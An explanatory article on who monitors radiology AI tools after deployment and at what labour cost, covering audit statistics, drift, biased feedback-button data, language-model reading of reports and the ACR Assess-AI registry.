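# Who should monitor clinical AI in radiology after deployment, and what the monitoring costs in labour

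## What is there to monitor once a radiology AI tool is in use?

Radiology AI software analyses medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and passes a result to a radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images and writes the report. Some tools move urgent scans up the queue, while others mark a suspicious spot or measure an organ. Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly checking whether a tool still performs as expected at the sites that use it. It involves the vendor that makes or sells the tool, the health system (a hospital, hospital group or imaging practice) that runs it, and the radiologists who read scans with it.

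Most of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised are for radiology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), that count reflects the FDA's update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June. The FDA cautions that its list is not comprehensive, and authorisation does not show how many hospitals use a device.

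Nearly all of these devices (1,553) came through 510(k) clearance, which requires the vendor to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for the devices authorised by December 2025, and could link 34 to a registered prospective trial and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Much of the evidence on how these tools perform on ordinary patients therefore has to be collected after they are sold.

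### One scan, from scanner to report

Since the end of 2020, Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, has used Qure.ai's qER tool to look for bleeding inside the skull on urgent head CTs. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool fits into Medica's work.

Suppose a hospital scans the head of a patient who has had a fall and sends the images to Medica, where software gives the scan a probability score between 0 and 1 for haemorrhage. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the software flags the scan as a priority in the radiologist's worklist and adds an extra image outlining the suspected bleed. The radiologist then reads the whole scan and writes the report that the treating doctors act on.

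A failure can occur before the tool analyses anything. Hospitals usually route images to it automatically, using rules that match the labels a scanner attaches to each series. If a technologist renames a series, the rule no longer matches and the scan never reaches the tool. Where the worklist shows only positive flags, the radiologist cannot tell that scan from one the tool has analysed and found clear.

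The tool may also receive a scan but give the wrong result. When Medica's auditors rechecked a sample of scans, they found 16 bleeds the tool had missed. Nine were subarachnoid haemorrhages, which lie in the space around the brain, and the auditors described eight of these as small or tiny. They also found 69 false alarms. Patient movement had spoiled the image in 21 of them, and the tool had mistaken a tumour for blood in 15 and a calcified structure for blood in 14.

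A reader can also misuse a correct result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an odd example from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 imaging tools it built itself. A new user wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool but kept interacting with those of a body-composition tool in the same list, and such interactions allow information into the patient's record. Both tools were working normally, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. The team noticed because the weekly count of interactions had jumped, and it then revised its training material.

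### Counting right and wrong results

In the Medica audit, 30 radiologists reviewed a random sample of 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals, taken between September 2023 and January 2024. Comparing their conclusions with the AI's output gives four counts.

| | Auditor found a bleed | Auditor found no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a bleed | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| AI flagged nothing | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
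| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The tool flagged 96 of the 112 patients who had a bleed, a sensitivity of 85.7%. It left 1,134 of the 1,203 patients without a bleed unflagged, a specificity of 94.3%. Of its 165 flags, 96 were correct, a positive predictive value of 58.2%, so a radiologist at Medica who opens a flagged scan will find no bleed about four times in ten.

Frequent false flags are fairly normal for this kind of tool. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* covers another haemorrhage detector, tested on 432 emergency scans. Its sensitivity was 98.1% and its specificity was 89.7%. Its positive predictive value was 56.7%, so about 43% of its flags were false. Most patients who have a head CT are not bleeding, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

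The positive predictive value can fall even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the Medica sample, 8.5% of patients had a bleed. If the hospitals began to scan many more low-risk patients and that share dropped to 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 23%. Radiologists would probably complain that the AI had got worse, and understandably, because a larger share of the alerts they saw would be false.

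A different problem with sensitivity is that it rests on few cases. Only 112 of the 1,315 scans showed a bleed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.8% to 91.6%. An audit of that size, with 30 radiologists taking part, could not reliably detect a true fall in sensitivity from 86% to 80%. Sensitivity also varies with the patients scanned. Pettet and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same product that found a sensitivity of about 97% on a Swedish stroke registry and about 82% on a set of scans from India.

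### What stands in for the truth

All these numbers depend on the reference standard the AI result is checked against, which could be a biopsy, a panel of experts or a later scan. In routine work a hospital rarely has any of these for every patient, but it does have the radiologist's report.

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, set out the joint position of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They accept that a hospital cannot work out sensitivity or specificity in real time, so they suggest comparing the AI result with the final report, where possible, as a surrogate for accuracy. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The method they heard about most often was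 similar, a manual review of old cases to compare AI results with reports. When the AI and the report disagree, the case is called discordant, and someone has to look at it again to decide which was wrong.

Radiologists' reports are convenient to compare with AI results because they already exist. But the radiologist has often seen the AI result before writing the report, so the two are not independent. If the software misses a small bleed and the radiologist, perhaps reassured, misses it too, the case counts as agreement. The comparison therefore finds errors only when the AI and the report disagree, and misses the errors they share, which are the most likely to harm patients.

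Medica's audit did better than this, because a second radiologist reviewed each scan. But the auditors could see the AI output and the first report, and each scan had only one auditor. Pettet and colleagues (four of the seven authors work for Qure.ai) therefore use the term "agreement" with radiologists instead of sensitivity and specificity, although the arithmetic is identical. They also sampled only scans that the tool had successfully analysed, so the audit could not have found any that never reached the tool.

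Developers have proposed tools that would report normal chest X-rays with no human reader, which would remove even the imperfect standard that a radiologist's reading provides. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits of discrepancies between readers would then be impossible, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

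### Why a model that never changes can get worse

A "locked" model has internal settings that stay fixed after release, so it returns the same score if given the same image twice. Checking it once is still not enough, because Brady and colleagues tell users to expect its performance to decline. The reason is drift, a change in images, patients or practice after deployment that can make a tool perform worse.

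Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that developers often fix a tool's threshold in advance from validation data, assuming that later patients and images will resemble those data. Suppose a tool flags scans that score above 0.5, and small bleeds typically score 0.55. The hospital then updates its scanner software, which makes the images slightly smoother, and the same bleeds now score 0.45. The tool misses them even though its own code hasn't changed.

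Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, classify such changes by which probabilities shift. X stands for the input (here the image) and Y for the diagnosis.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the chance of the diagnosis given the image, stays the same. A model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones is their example, and a new scanner can have a similar effect.
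- In label shift, P(Y) changes, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common, while patients with the disease look as they did before. The low-risk head CTs above are a case of this.
- In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. New guidelines may attach a different diagnosis to the same findings, and then yesterday's right answer is wrong.

These kinds of drift tend to be gradual, so they can go unnoticed. Guan and colleagues distinguish them from sudden failures, which a single corrupted or very unusual input can cause.

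There is little public evidence on how often this happens to tools in clinical use. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph that follows a triage tool on one scanner. It shows a software update in week 6, an alert in week 7, a pause while engineers fixed the image processing, and a return to normal readings by week 10. The graph tracks how far the tool's predictions had shifted, not how many were wrong. Its caption names no hospital, so the example may be hypothetical.

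The Mayo Clinic has firmer evidence from three of its tools. One maps nerve-fibre pathways on MRI scans and averages 29 runs a week. Cook and colleagues found that its weekly count had dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the MRI series, which no longer matched the routing rule. Support staff ran the tool by hand on request until the team had rewritten the rule. A prostate tool, which averaged 32 runs a week, also fell to zero after a change in the hospital's technical systems, and Mayo retired it. The third tool, which outlines arteries of the head and neck so that specialists can build 3D models, often crashed without producing anything. The median turnaround was 19 minutes when it worked and 44 minutes when it failed and the specialists had to start from scratch.

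A hospital would certainly want to know about this degradation, but it is not the kind the societies warn of. The models were as accurate as before whenever they ran, and the infrastructure around them had broken. It is at least as likely that few people have looked for accuracy drift as that it is rare in practice. Cook and colleagues found few, if any, published accounts of monitoring radiology AI in practice, and Mayo, which put its first tool into use in 2019, began monitoring in earnest only in the spring of 2024.

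### Different tools leave different traces

A triage tool changes the order in which radiologists read scans. It gives one yes-or-no result for each scan, which a hospital can compare with the radiologist's report fairly easily. However, the harm from a miss is a delayed reading, which the report does not record. To measure the delay, someone has to check when the scan arrived and when a radiologist opened it.

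A detection tool also marks where the finding is, so simply comparing its result with the radiology report can overstate its accuracy. If the tool outlines a harmless calcification in a patient who has a bleed elsewhere, the AI and the report both record "bleed" and the case counts as a success. Only a person looking at the image would notice the error. Medica's tool both flags cases in the queue and outlines the finding for the person reading the scan.

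Measurement tools, which give the volume of a kidney or the outline of a vessel, don't produce a yes-or-no answer to compare with the radiologist's, and radiologists seldom measure the same thing by hand. The best evidence is whether people accept or correct the output. At Mayo, radiologists can accept, reject or send back the results of four tools. For three others, the hospital keeps the corrected outlines so the team can see how much each one was changed. Tools that only clean up or combine images leave even less evidence, since radiologists often use the result without mentioning it in the report.

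Report-drafting tools write text for the radiologist to edit and sign. Monitors can compare the draft with the signed report, but this comparison misses any false sentence that the radiologist fails to delete. The FDA has a related concern about drafting tools that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In an August 2026 discussion paper, summarised in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency noted that their fabrications may appear authentic to users. Mesko found that no device on the FDA's authorised list uses generative AI, so there is no cleared US product of this kind whose record one could examine.

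### What each party can see

The vendor knows what data the model was trained on, where its threshold is set, what changed between versions, and the raw score behind each flag. Outsiders often lack this information. Pettet and colleagues could not test how the tool would have performed at other thresholds because they had no access to the probability scores, even with Qure.ai staff among the authors. The vendor, however, usually lacks data on outcomes. Device law requires it to collect safety and performance data after sale (post-market surveillance), but the reports and later scans are in the hospital's systems, and radiologists told Chow and colleagues that approval to share data can be slow enough to limit what vendors can monitor.

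The health system holds those data. It also knows, or can find out, when a scanner got new software, when a clinic began sending different patients, and whether yesterday's scans reached the tool. It generally knows little about how the model works internally, and vendors disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to predict which local changes will matter.

Only the radiologist reading the case can recognise that an outlined area is a calcification, or know that the patient moved. But radiologists see one case at a time, which makes error rates hard to perceive. At the error rate in the Medica audit, the tool misses a bleed about once in every 82 scans. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss one about once in every 47. A radiologist who reads a few head CTs per shift, and does not catch every miss, would have little chance of noticing the change.

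Mayo is unusual because it is both a vendor and a health system. When the count for its nerve-fibre tool fell to zero, the tool's developers could ask the MRI technologists what had changed. An outside vendor with access to logs might have seen the same drop, but it would have needed the hospital to explain it.

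## What happens when radiologists are asked to rate the AI's results?

Some products have an on-screen feedback button that radiologists can use to record whether they agree with the AI's result. Monitoring the tool this way seems to require little extra work, because the radiologist has already looked at both the image and the result. The little evidence available suggests that radiologists leave most results unrated and respond more readily to mistakes than to correct results.

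### What radiologists said they were doing

Chow and colleagues approached 36 radiologists who had worked with AI or shown an interest in it. Three declined, 17 did not reply, and 16 agreed to talk, ten of them in Europe and six in the United States. The interviews took place between April and June 2024 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI at the time, largely because their projects were still in early validation. Much of what they described was therefore testing done before wider use, which they thought could later become a basis for monitoring.

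Old AI results were usually compared with reports by hand. To make this easier, one participant's project had radiologists add a predefined code for their conclusion to each chest X-ray report, so that nobody had to interpret the free text. Only one participant, in the United States, had software extract the diagnoses from reports.

Other methods relied on radiologists to report cases. Some saved wrong or interesting cases to a special folder in the PACS, the system a hospital uses to store and display scans, and the AI team reviewed them later. Others uploaded anonymised scans to a secure server for the vendor, or used a QR code to open a structured form. Local AI leads, who had time for this in their job plans, reviewed the cases, explained to colleagues what was causing the software's errors, and passed the findings to the vendor. Two participants also sent surveys to people who never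 use the software, including referring doctors and patients.

The most common complaint was a lack of time. One European radiologist had done the work without pay or recognition of the hours. Help from vendors varied. An American radiologist with more than 30 years' experience said the vendor had suggested no way to monitor its product and had set up no channel for feedback. The same radiologist pointed out that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what users should report.

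Most participants thought that the vendor and the healthcare provider should share responsibility for monitoring. Several thought the provider should take the larger share because it owes the patient a duty of care, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought it fair for vendors to compensate hospitals for supplying performance data, for instance with a discount or paid research time.

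Chow and colleagues recruited participants through publications, talks and professional networks such as LinkedIn, so the sample consists of people who already cared about AI. It leaves out radiologists with no interest in AI, who are presumably the least likely to press a feedback button. The interviewer already knew nine of the 16 participants and worked for a radiology AI company at the time. He analysed the transcripts alone, and the participants did not check his findings. The study is a good guide to the kinds of methods and complaints, but 16 participants are too few to establish how common each one is.

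Larger surveys give a rough idea of how many users monitor AI. In a 2022 European Society of Radiology survey cited by Chow and colleagues, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites a national sample of US hospitals, not specific to radiology, in which 58.1% monitored AI after putting it into use in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology still relies heavily on informal comments from users, occasional audits and reports of adverse events.

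### The price of one more click

Several radiologists interviewed by Chow et al. said that their peers would not reliably record AI errors, even with a button on the screen. Participant P4, who used AI on head and lung CTs, explained that "one of the selling points of AI is to reduce the radiologist burden" and that asking for a click every time "doesn't really serve that purpose".

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts, most of them at universities, and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays every day. The radiologists considered feedback essential and particularly wanted to report recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows or ECG leads that the software mistook for disease. But both groups insisted that giving feedback must not disrupt reading,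 and one AI expert said that even a single extra click was unacceptable if a doctor had to repeat it 100 times.

The same experts said that marking a result "right" or "wrong" does little to improve a model. They wanted more detail, because an experienced reader can describe the type of error, where it is in the body and what probably caused it. The most useful feedback for developers therefore also takes the longest to give.

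Participant P1 in the earlier interviews objected more fundamentally that a button for agreeing or disagreeing is "not monitoring, that's alert reporting". P1 explained that some people click and others don't, and that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring* (2020) makes a similar distinction, defining feedback as an expert's finding on a case and monitoring as the continuous gathering of such findings while the tool is in use. By that definition, a button could be part of a monitoring system, but only if readers used it steadily enough for their clicks to represent the tool's ordinary performance.

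### How often people respond

Few hospitals or vendors have published how often clinicians use these controls. One of the few published figures comes from PACS-AI, an open-source platform installed at six Canadian institutions and described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026). A hospital runs the platform on its own computers. The platform sends each suitable scan to the right model, displays the result in a viewer that clinicians already know, and logs any feedback on the result against the exact model version that produced it.

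The platform's designers tried to make feedback quick without reducing it to a yes or no. A clinician can mark agreement or disagreement, correct the label, give a reason for being uncertain, flag a poor image, and record what was done next. A negative rating opens a fixed list of questions about what was wrong. The platform also logs any corrections the clinician makes to an outline the model has drawn. Kadoury and colleagues consider these edits more informative than an agree-or-disagree flag, and recording them takes no extra time when the clinician needed to fix the outline anyway.

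Clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated 14.9% of the reports the models returned in the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, and 498 of their 638 ratings (78.1%) were positive. The institute is a cardiology centre, and the models it routinely uses analyse coronary angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. The platform has 25 users there, and some of the people who built it work at the institute. A general radiology department without that connection could easily get a lower response rate.

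Coverage of 14.9% implies roughly 4,280 reports, of which about 3,640 received no rating. The true share of good results would be 12% if all the unrated results were wrong and 97% if they were all right. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the ratings alone where between them the true share falls. Kadoury and colleagues warn against reading the agreement rate as an estimate of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than concordant ones.

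*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows a commercial tool through 112 medical facilities in Moscow. Radiologists could press "agree" or "disagree" at their workstations, and 33 volunteers gave 8,406 responses, 20.8% of them disagreements. The tool processed 593,261 studies during the monitoring period, so the responses amount to about 1.4% of its output. The volunteers did not necessarily read all those mammograms, so this is not their response rate. Vasilev and colleagues call the agreement promising, but they do not report how the volunteers chose which cases to rate.

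Clicks are an incomplete record of use even when clicking helps the radiologist. At the Mayo Clinic, pressing "accept" sends the AI result to the image archive, where it can become part of the report. Cook and colleagues still think these clicks probably undercount use, because radiologists can look at a result and rely on it without pressing anything.

Formal reports about faulty devices also seem scarce. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, covered a session at that year's European Congress of Radiology where Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, gave an estimate, not a measured figure, that AI users may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. He said many of these are harmless but all need to be reported, and that very few people publish such reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that adverse event reports are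 probably not enough to monitor a tool, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

### Why clicks give a misleading error rate

A low response would matter less if readers rated a random selection of cases. An invented example shows what happens when they don't.

Suppose a tool analyses 1,000 studies and gets 50 wrong, a true error rate of 5%. Radiologists rate 40% of the wrong results, because errors annoy them, and 10% of the correct ones. The hospital receives 20 ratings for wrong results and 95 for correct results, so its dashboard shows an error rate of 17% (20 out of 115).

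During a busy winter, the tired radiologists now respond to only 20% of the errors. The dashboard shows 10 errors in 105 responses, or about 10%, so the tool appears to have improved a great deal even though it hasn't changed.

Now suppose the tool really does get worse while the readers are still tired, and its error rate doubles to 10%. They respond to 20 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 correct results, which gives an apparent error rate of 18%. The dashboard showed almost the same rate at the start, so a serious decline would be easy to miss.

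| | True error rate | Errors clicked | Correct results clicked | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert readers | 5% | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Tired readers, same tool | 5% | 10 | 95 | 10% |
| Tired readers, worse tool | 10% | 20 | 90 | 18% |

The apparent odds of an error equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the response rate on errors to the response rate on correct results. In the first case, the true odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 4, so the apparent odds are 4 to 19, an apparent error rate of 17%. If the ratio were 2, the apparent odds would be 2 to 19, or about 10%.

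Collecting more clicks therefore does not solve the problem. If every reader responded twice as often to everything, the ratio would stay at 4 and the dashboard would still show 17%, but the larger number of responses would make that figure look more reliable. A hospital that knew the ratio could correct for it. However, to find the ratio, someone would have to check a sample that the readers had not picked, and that sample would give the error rate directly.

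The example also optimistically assumes that radiologists recognise the AI's errors. A radiologist misled by an error will either give no rating or approve the result. Comparisons between the AI result and the radiologist's report miss these errors for the same reason.

These effects make even a rising approval rate hard to interpret. PACS-AI compares the approval rate with a threshold that the hospital sets, and a rate below it triggers a re-examination of the model. In Montreal, weekly approval rose over the 13 weeks. The models' results may have become more useful, the clinicians may have learned what to expect from them, or the most dissatisfied users may have stopped rating.

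The Moscow team also had a source of information that did not depend on radiologists choosing to give feedback. Each month an expert radiologist reviewed a random sample of the tool's results, 20 studies in 2021 and 80 in 2022. Samples of this size give imprecise estimates. If an expert finds four errors in 80 studies, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 12%. The busy readers' habits don't bias these estimates, but the reviewer's own habits can. When the tool's scores dropped in months 15 and 16, Vasilev and colleagues attributed the drop to staff turnover, because a different expert had taken over the reviews.

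### What counts as agreement

Agreement rates also depend on how the people running the system define agreement. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports on a chest X-ray system in Thailand and sorts comparisons with radiologists into four categories: agree, edit, add and reject. "Add" means that the radiologist reported something the AI had missed. The paper counts 18,596 of 19,871 cases (93.6%) as concordant, including the "add" cases, because it considers the radiologist to have supplemented the AI's findings without contradicting them.

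This is a defensible measure of how often the software and the radiologist directly conflict, but it is misleading as a measure of safety, because a tool that overlooks a lung tumour and marks something harmless would count as agreeing with the radiologist who found the tumour. In Montreal, the most common reason for a negative rating was a missed, clinically relevant finding (41 of 140 cases). If the institute had counted those 41 as agreement, its approval rate would have been 84.5% instead of 78.1%.

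When radiologists can only press "agree" or "disagree", each of them has to decide how to rate a partly correct result. If the AI finds the main abnormality but misses a small one, one radiologist might press "agree" and a colleague "disagree". Before comparing two products by their agreement rates, a hospital should therefore find out how each vendor, or each group of readers, treats partly correct results.

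### What feedback is still good for

A single report can establish that a certain failure happens, but not how often the tool fails. For rare failures, that report may be the only warning, because a monthly sample of 80 studies will usually contain none of them.

Error reports become more useful when someone looks for patterns across them. Staff at Mayo file an electronic ticket when they find an error, and the system sorts tickets by severity before the technical team investigates. Many tickets came from the specialists whose artery-outlining tool kept crashing. According to Cook and colleagues, each case looked unique when it arrived, and nobody could find the cause. At the annual review in 2024, the team reviewed the failures together and saw that many involved images from new photon-counting CT scanners. The tool could not handle the very large images with very thin slices that these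 scanners often produced.

The team changed the routing rules to stop sending the tool images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model. The rule change also saved the specialists some waiting, because the tool had often run for more than an hour on a large scan before failing, longer than they typically needed to draw the outline themselves. The team had learned of the problem from the tickets, but needed the scanner settings recorded for each run to find the cause.

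Radiologists also notice problems that no measure of accuracy would include. Of the 140 negative ratings in Montreal, 24 were for unclear or long-winded text, 14 were for slow results, and another 19 were for using the wrong series of images or confusing left and right. A vendor can act on such specific complaints without knowing how representative they are.

Users can also ask for features that a tool lacks. Before each annual review, Mayo asks everyone who uses a tool for comments. Users of AutoFuse, which aligns PET scans with CT or MRI, said it saved them a lot of time, but they wanted it to work with more radiotracers, the radioactive substances that patients receive before a PET scan. The hospital made that its next project for the tool. In Moscow, the developer added a new category of findings and the standard classification for mammograms at radiologists' request.

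The AI leads interviewed by Chow and colleagues also used flagged cases to teach radiologists about the software's errors. A radiologist who knows that the software mistakes ECG leads for disease can dismiss that false alarm quickly, and one who knows which bleeds it tends to miss can look harder for them. Teaching takes only a handful of good examples, which is about as many as a feedback button can be relied on to supply.

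### What keeps the reports coming

People are more willing to report problems if they learn what came of their earlier reports. Participant P7, who worked with a fracture-detection tool, told Chow and colleagues that regular updates keep readers engaged and that "otherwise it just fades off and they go back to their routine". Mayo's ticket system notifies the person who reported an error when the team has resolved it.

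Radiologists also need to be able to report cases from the screen they are working on. At the session Carey covered, Harvey said that busy radiologists will not search a manual for an email address to report one case. He argued that vendors of high-risk devices should let users report individual cases directly, or work with PACS or AI marketplace suppliers to provide this. At the same session, Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot project by the German radiologist Peter Mildenberger that aims to let radiologists reject an AI result inside the PACS when it is badly wrong. Morozov added that someone would have to check the rejected results. Otherwise, the rejections would only accumulate in a database, and radiologists would have little reason to keep submitting them.

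Some radiologists stay silent for a different reason, which is that they worry a recorded disagreement with the AI could be used against them. When audience members asked about this, Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. He said that a department where everyone keeps disagreeing with the software has a problem with its AI, but that if only one radiologist keeps disagreeing, the problem may lie with that radiologist.

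His distinction makes statistical sense, but it probably won't reassure the people who asked, because it confirms that a manager could use their clicks to judge them. A worried radiologist is then safest pressing "agree" or not responding, which would make the tool look better than it is. Departments that want honest answers would do well to decide beforehand who can see individual responses and for what purpose.

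## Can software do the monitoring instead?

Monitoring software can use records hospitals already produce, such as radiology reports, scanner settings, the AI tool's results and logs of what users did with them, so it doesn't depend on radiologists pressing a feedback button. It can check every scan, which no human auditor has time to do, but people still have to set it up and investigate what it finds.

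### Using a language model to read the reports

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the radiology reports that a hospital compares with its AI tool's results. The monitoring software sends the model each final report with a fixed question, such as whether the report describes bleeding inside the skull, and the model answers yes or no. The software compares that answer with the AI tool's result for the same scan and lists any disagreement for a person to review.

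In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used software to monitor Viz.ai's commercial haemorrhage detector on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Eight open-source language models and a private version of OpenAI's GPT-4o each read the impression, the short conclusion of the radiology report. Two radiologists then read 1,726 impressions, including every case where the detector disagreed with the joint verdict of the open-source models and a small sample where the two agreed.

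In 236 of those impressions (14%), the radiologists couldn't tell whether the patient had an acute bleed. For example, an impression that reads only "no change" can't be interpreted without the previous report. Among the remaining 1,490, Llama 3.3, one of the best models, correctly flagged 85% of the reports that described a bleed, but it also flagged 28% of those that didn't. The smallest model did no better than chance. A common mistake was to count scalp swelling or bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

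These error rates are high partly because the radiologists mostly reviewed the awkward cases. Flanders and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices, in which a manual check of 200 scans found only one report in which the language model had missed a bleed. But the AI tool had flagged all 200 scans, so the check shows little about how well the language model reads reports on the much larger number of unflagged scans.

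The language model's mistakes on negative reports can badly distort the tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose a tool analyses 10,000 head CTs and flags 450 of the 500 that show a bleed, a sensitivity of 90%. The language model reads those 500 reports correctly but misreads 1% of the other 9,500, recording 95 bleeds that don't exist. The tool flagged hardly any of those 95 scans, so they count as misses, and its measured sensitivity drops to about 76%. If the hospital later bought a better language model, the measured sensitivity would rise even though the tool itself had not changed.

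Flanders and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They scored the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.522 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.571 when all nine models voted. A hospital that changes its language model should rerun some old reports through the new one before it looks for trends.

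People also have to test the language model before relying on it. For a study of 52,719 head CT reports, Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) had three trainee doctors label 500 exams by hand, and board-certified radiologists settled the labels for 100 of them. According to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, the 37-practice study used 1,000 radiologist-labelled reports. For each new type of finding, people have to write and test a new question for the model.

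The method catches disagreements on findings that radiologists routinely mention. Like a manual comparison with reports, it is little help with measurement tools or scans that never reached the AI. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans the detector failed to process.

### How Assess-AI compares hospitals

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, offers this kind of report comparison through Assess-AI, a registry (shared database) that compares how AI tools perform at different sites. A participating hospital installs a program called ACR Connect, which collects the data locally and helps remove details that identify patients.

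According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, four kinds of data then leave the hospital: the AI results, the text of the radiology reports, patient demographics, and metadata about the imaging study. The examination date is the only protected health information the registry requires. ACR (2025) explained in a letter to the FDA that the images stay at the hospital. The hospital is responsible for ensuring that the data are properly de-identified, and it can preview them before they are sent.

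ACR adds a question to each report, for example "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?", and a commercial language model returns the answer "positive" or "negative". ACR calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If the answer matches the AI result, the case is concordant. The hospital can compare its concordance rate with a national benchmark and rates at facilities matched by region, type, trauma level, and urban or rural setting.

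According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), when a hospital's rate drops, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version to see whether the drop followed an upgrade. They can also open a discordant case in a local application that shows the images, the report and the AI output together, and decide whether the report or the AI was wrong. ACR considers this expert review necessary because its automated labels can also be wrong.

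A useless tool can still have a high overall concordance rate. In the Medica audit described earlier, the AI and the auditors agreed on 1,230 of 1,315 scans, or 93.5%. A tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 91.5%, because most patients had no bleed. Hospitals would do better to measure separately how often the tool flags the bleeds that radiologists report and how often radiologists confirm its flags.

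In a 2026 announcement republished by The ICE Community, ACR listed 12 uses the registry supports, including bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs, and bone age. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and organisations new to ACR's registries also pay a one-time $500 fee.

It is hard to tell how many hospitals take part in Assess-AI. ACR's letter to the FDA lists 2,321 facilities on ACR Connect, but they may be using that software for the college's other registries. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities are in ARCH-AI, ACR's recognition programme for sites that follow its AI practices. ACR's *Interest Form* makes participation in Assess-AI a condition of that recognition, so the registry may well have several hundred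 member facilities, though these figures don't show how many send data regularly.

The FAQs, the letter and the announcement include no membership figure and no results from the registry, such as a typical concordance rate or a case of drift it detected. ACR has publicised a journal article about Assess-AI, but describes it as covering the service's design, infrastructure and functionality. For now, the argument for the registry depends on its design and on the studies of automated report reading.

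### Monitoring without knowing the right answer

Software can run some checks without a reference standard. It records what is normal for a tool, such as the number of scans processed, the patients' ages, the scanner model and the share of scans flagged, and raises an alert when any of these departs from normal. These alerts can arrive within a day or a week, long before anyone could collect enough confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy.

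The Mayo Clinic relies heavily on such checks for its 17 in-house tools, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook and colleagues describe three layers of work. Every day, software emails IT staff if a tool crashes or uses too much memory. Every week, the AI team examines charts of usage, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics. The normal range for usage comes from previous years, and the ranges for scanner settings and patient characteristics come from the data used to develop the tool. An unfamiliar scanner model triggers an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each tool in depth.

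IT staff and the AI team do most of this work. Imaging specialists correct the outlines that four of the tools draw, and radiologists report errors they notice during ordinary reading.

The weekly run counts showed the two routing failures described earlier, when a nerve-fibre tool and a prostate tool stopped receiving scans. Before 2024, Mayo often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for results to finish their reports. The artery-outlining tool was harder to diagnose. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, so anyone watching only the average could have missed the rise.

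None of these counts measures whether a result was correct. If a tool began to miss half of all tumours but still ran on every scan, its run count would look normal. A chart of how often it flagged a tumour might reveal the problem, but that rate would also fall if fewer patients had tumours.

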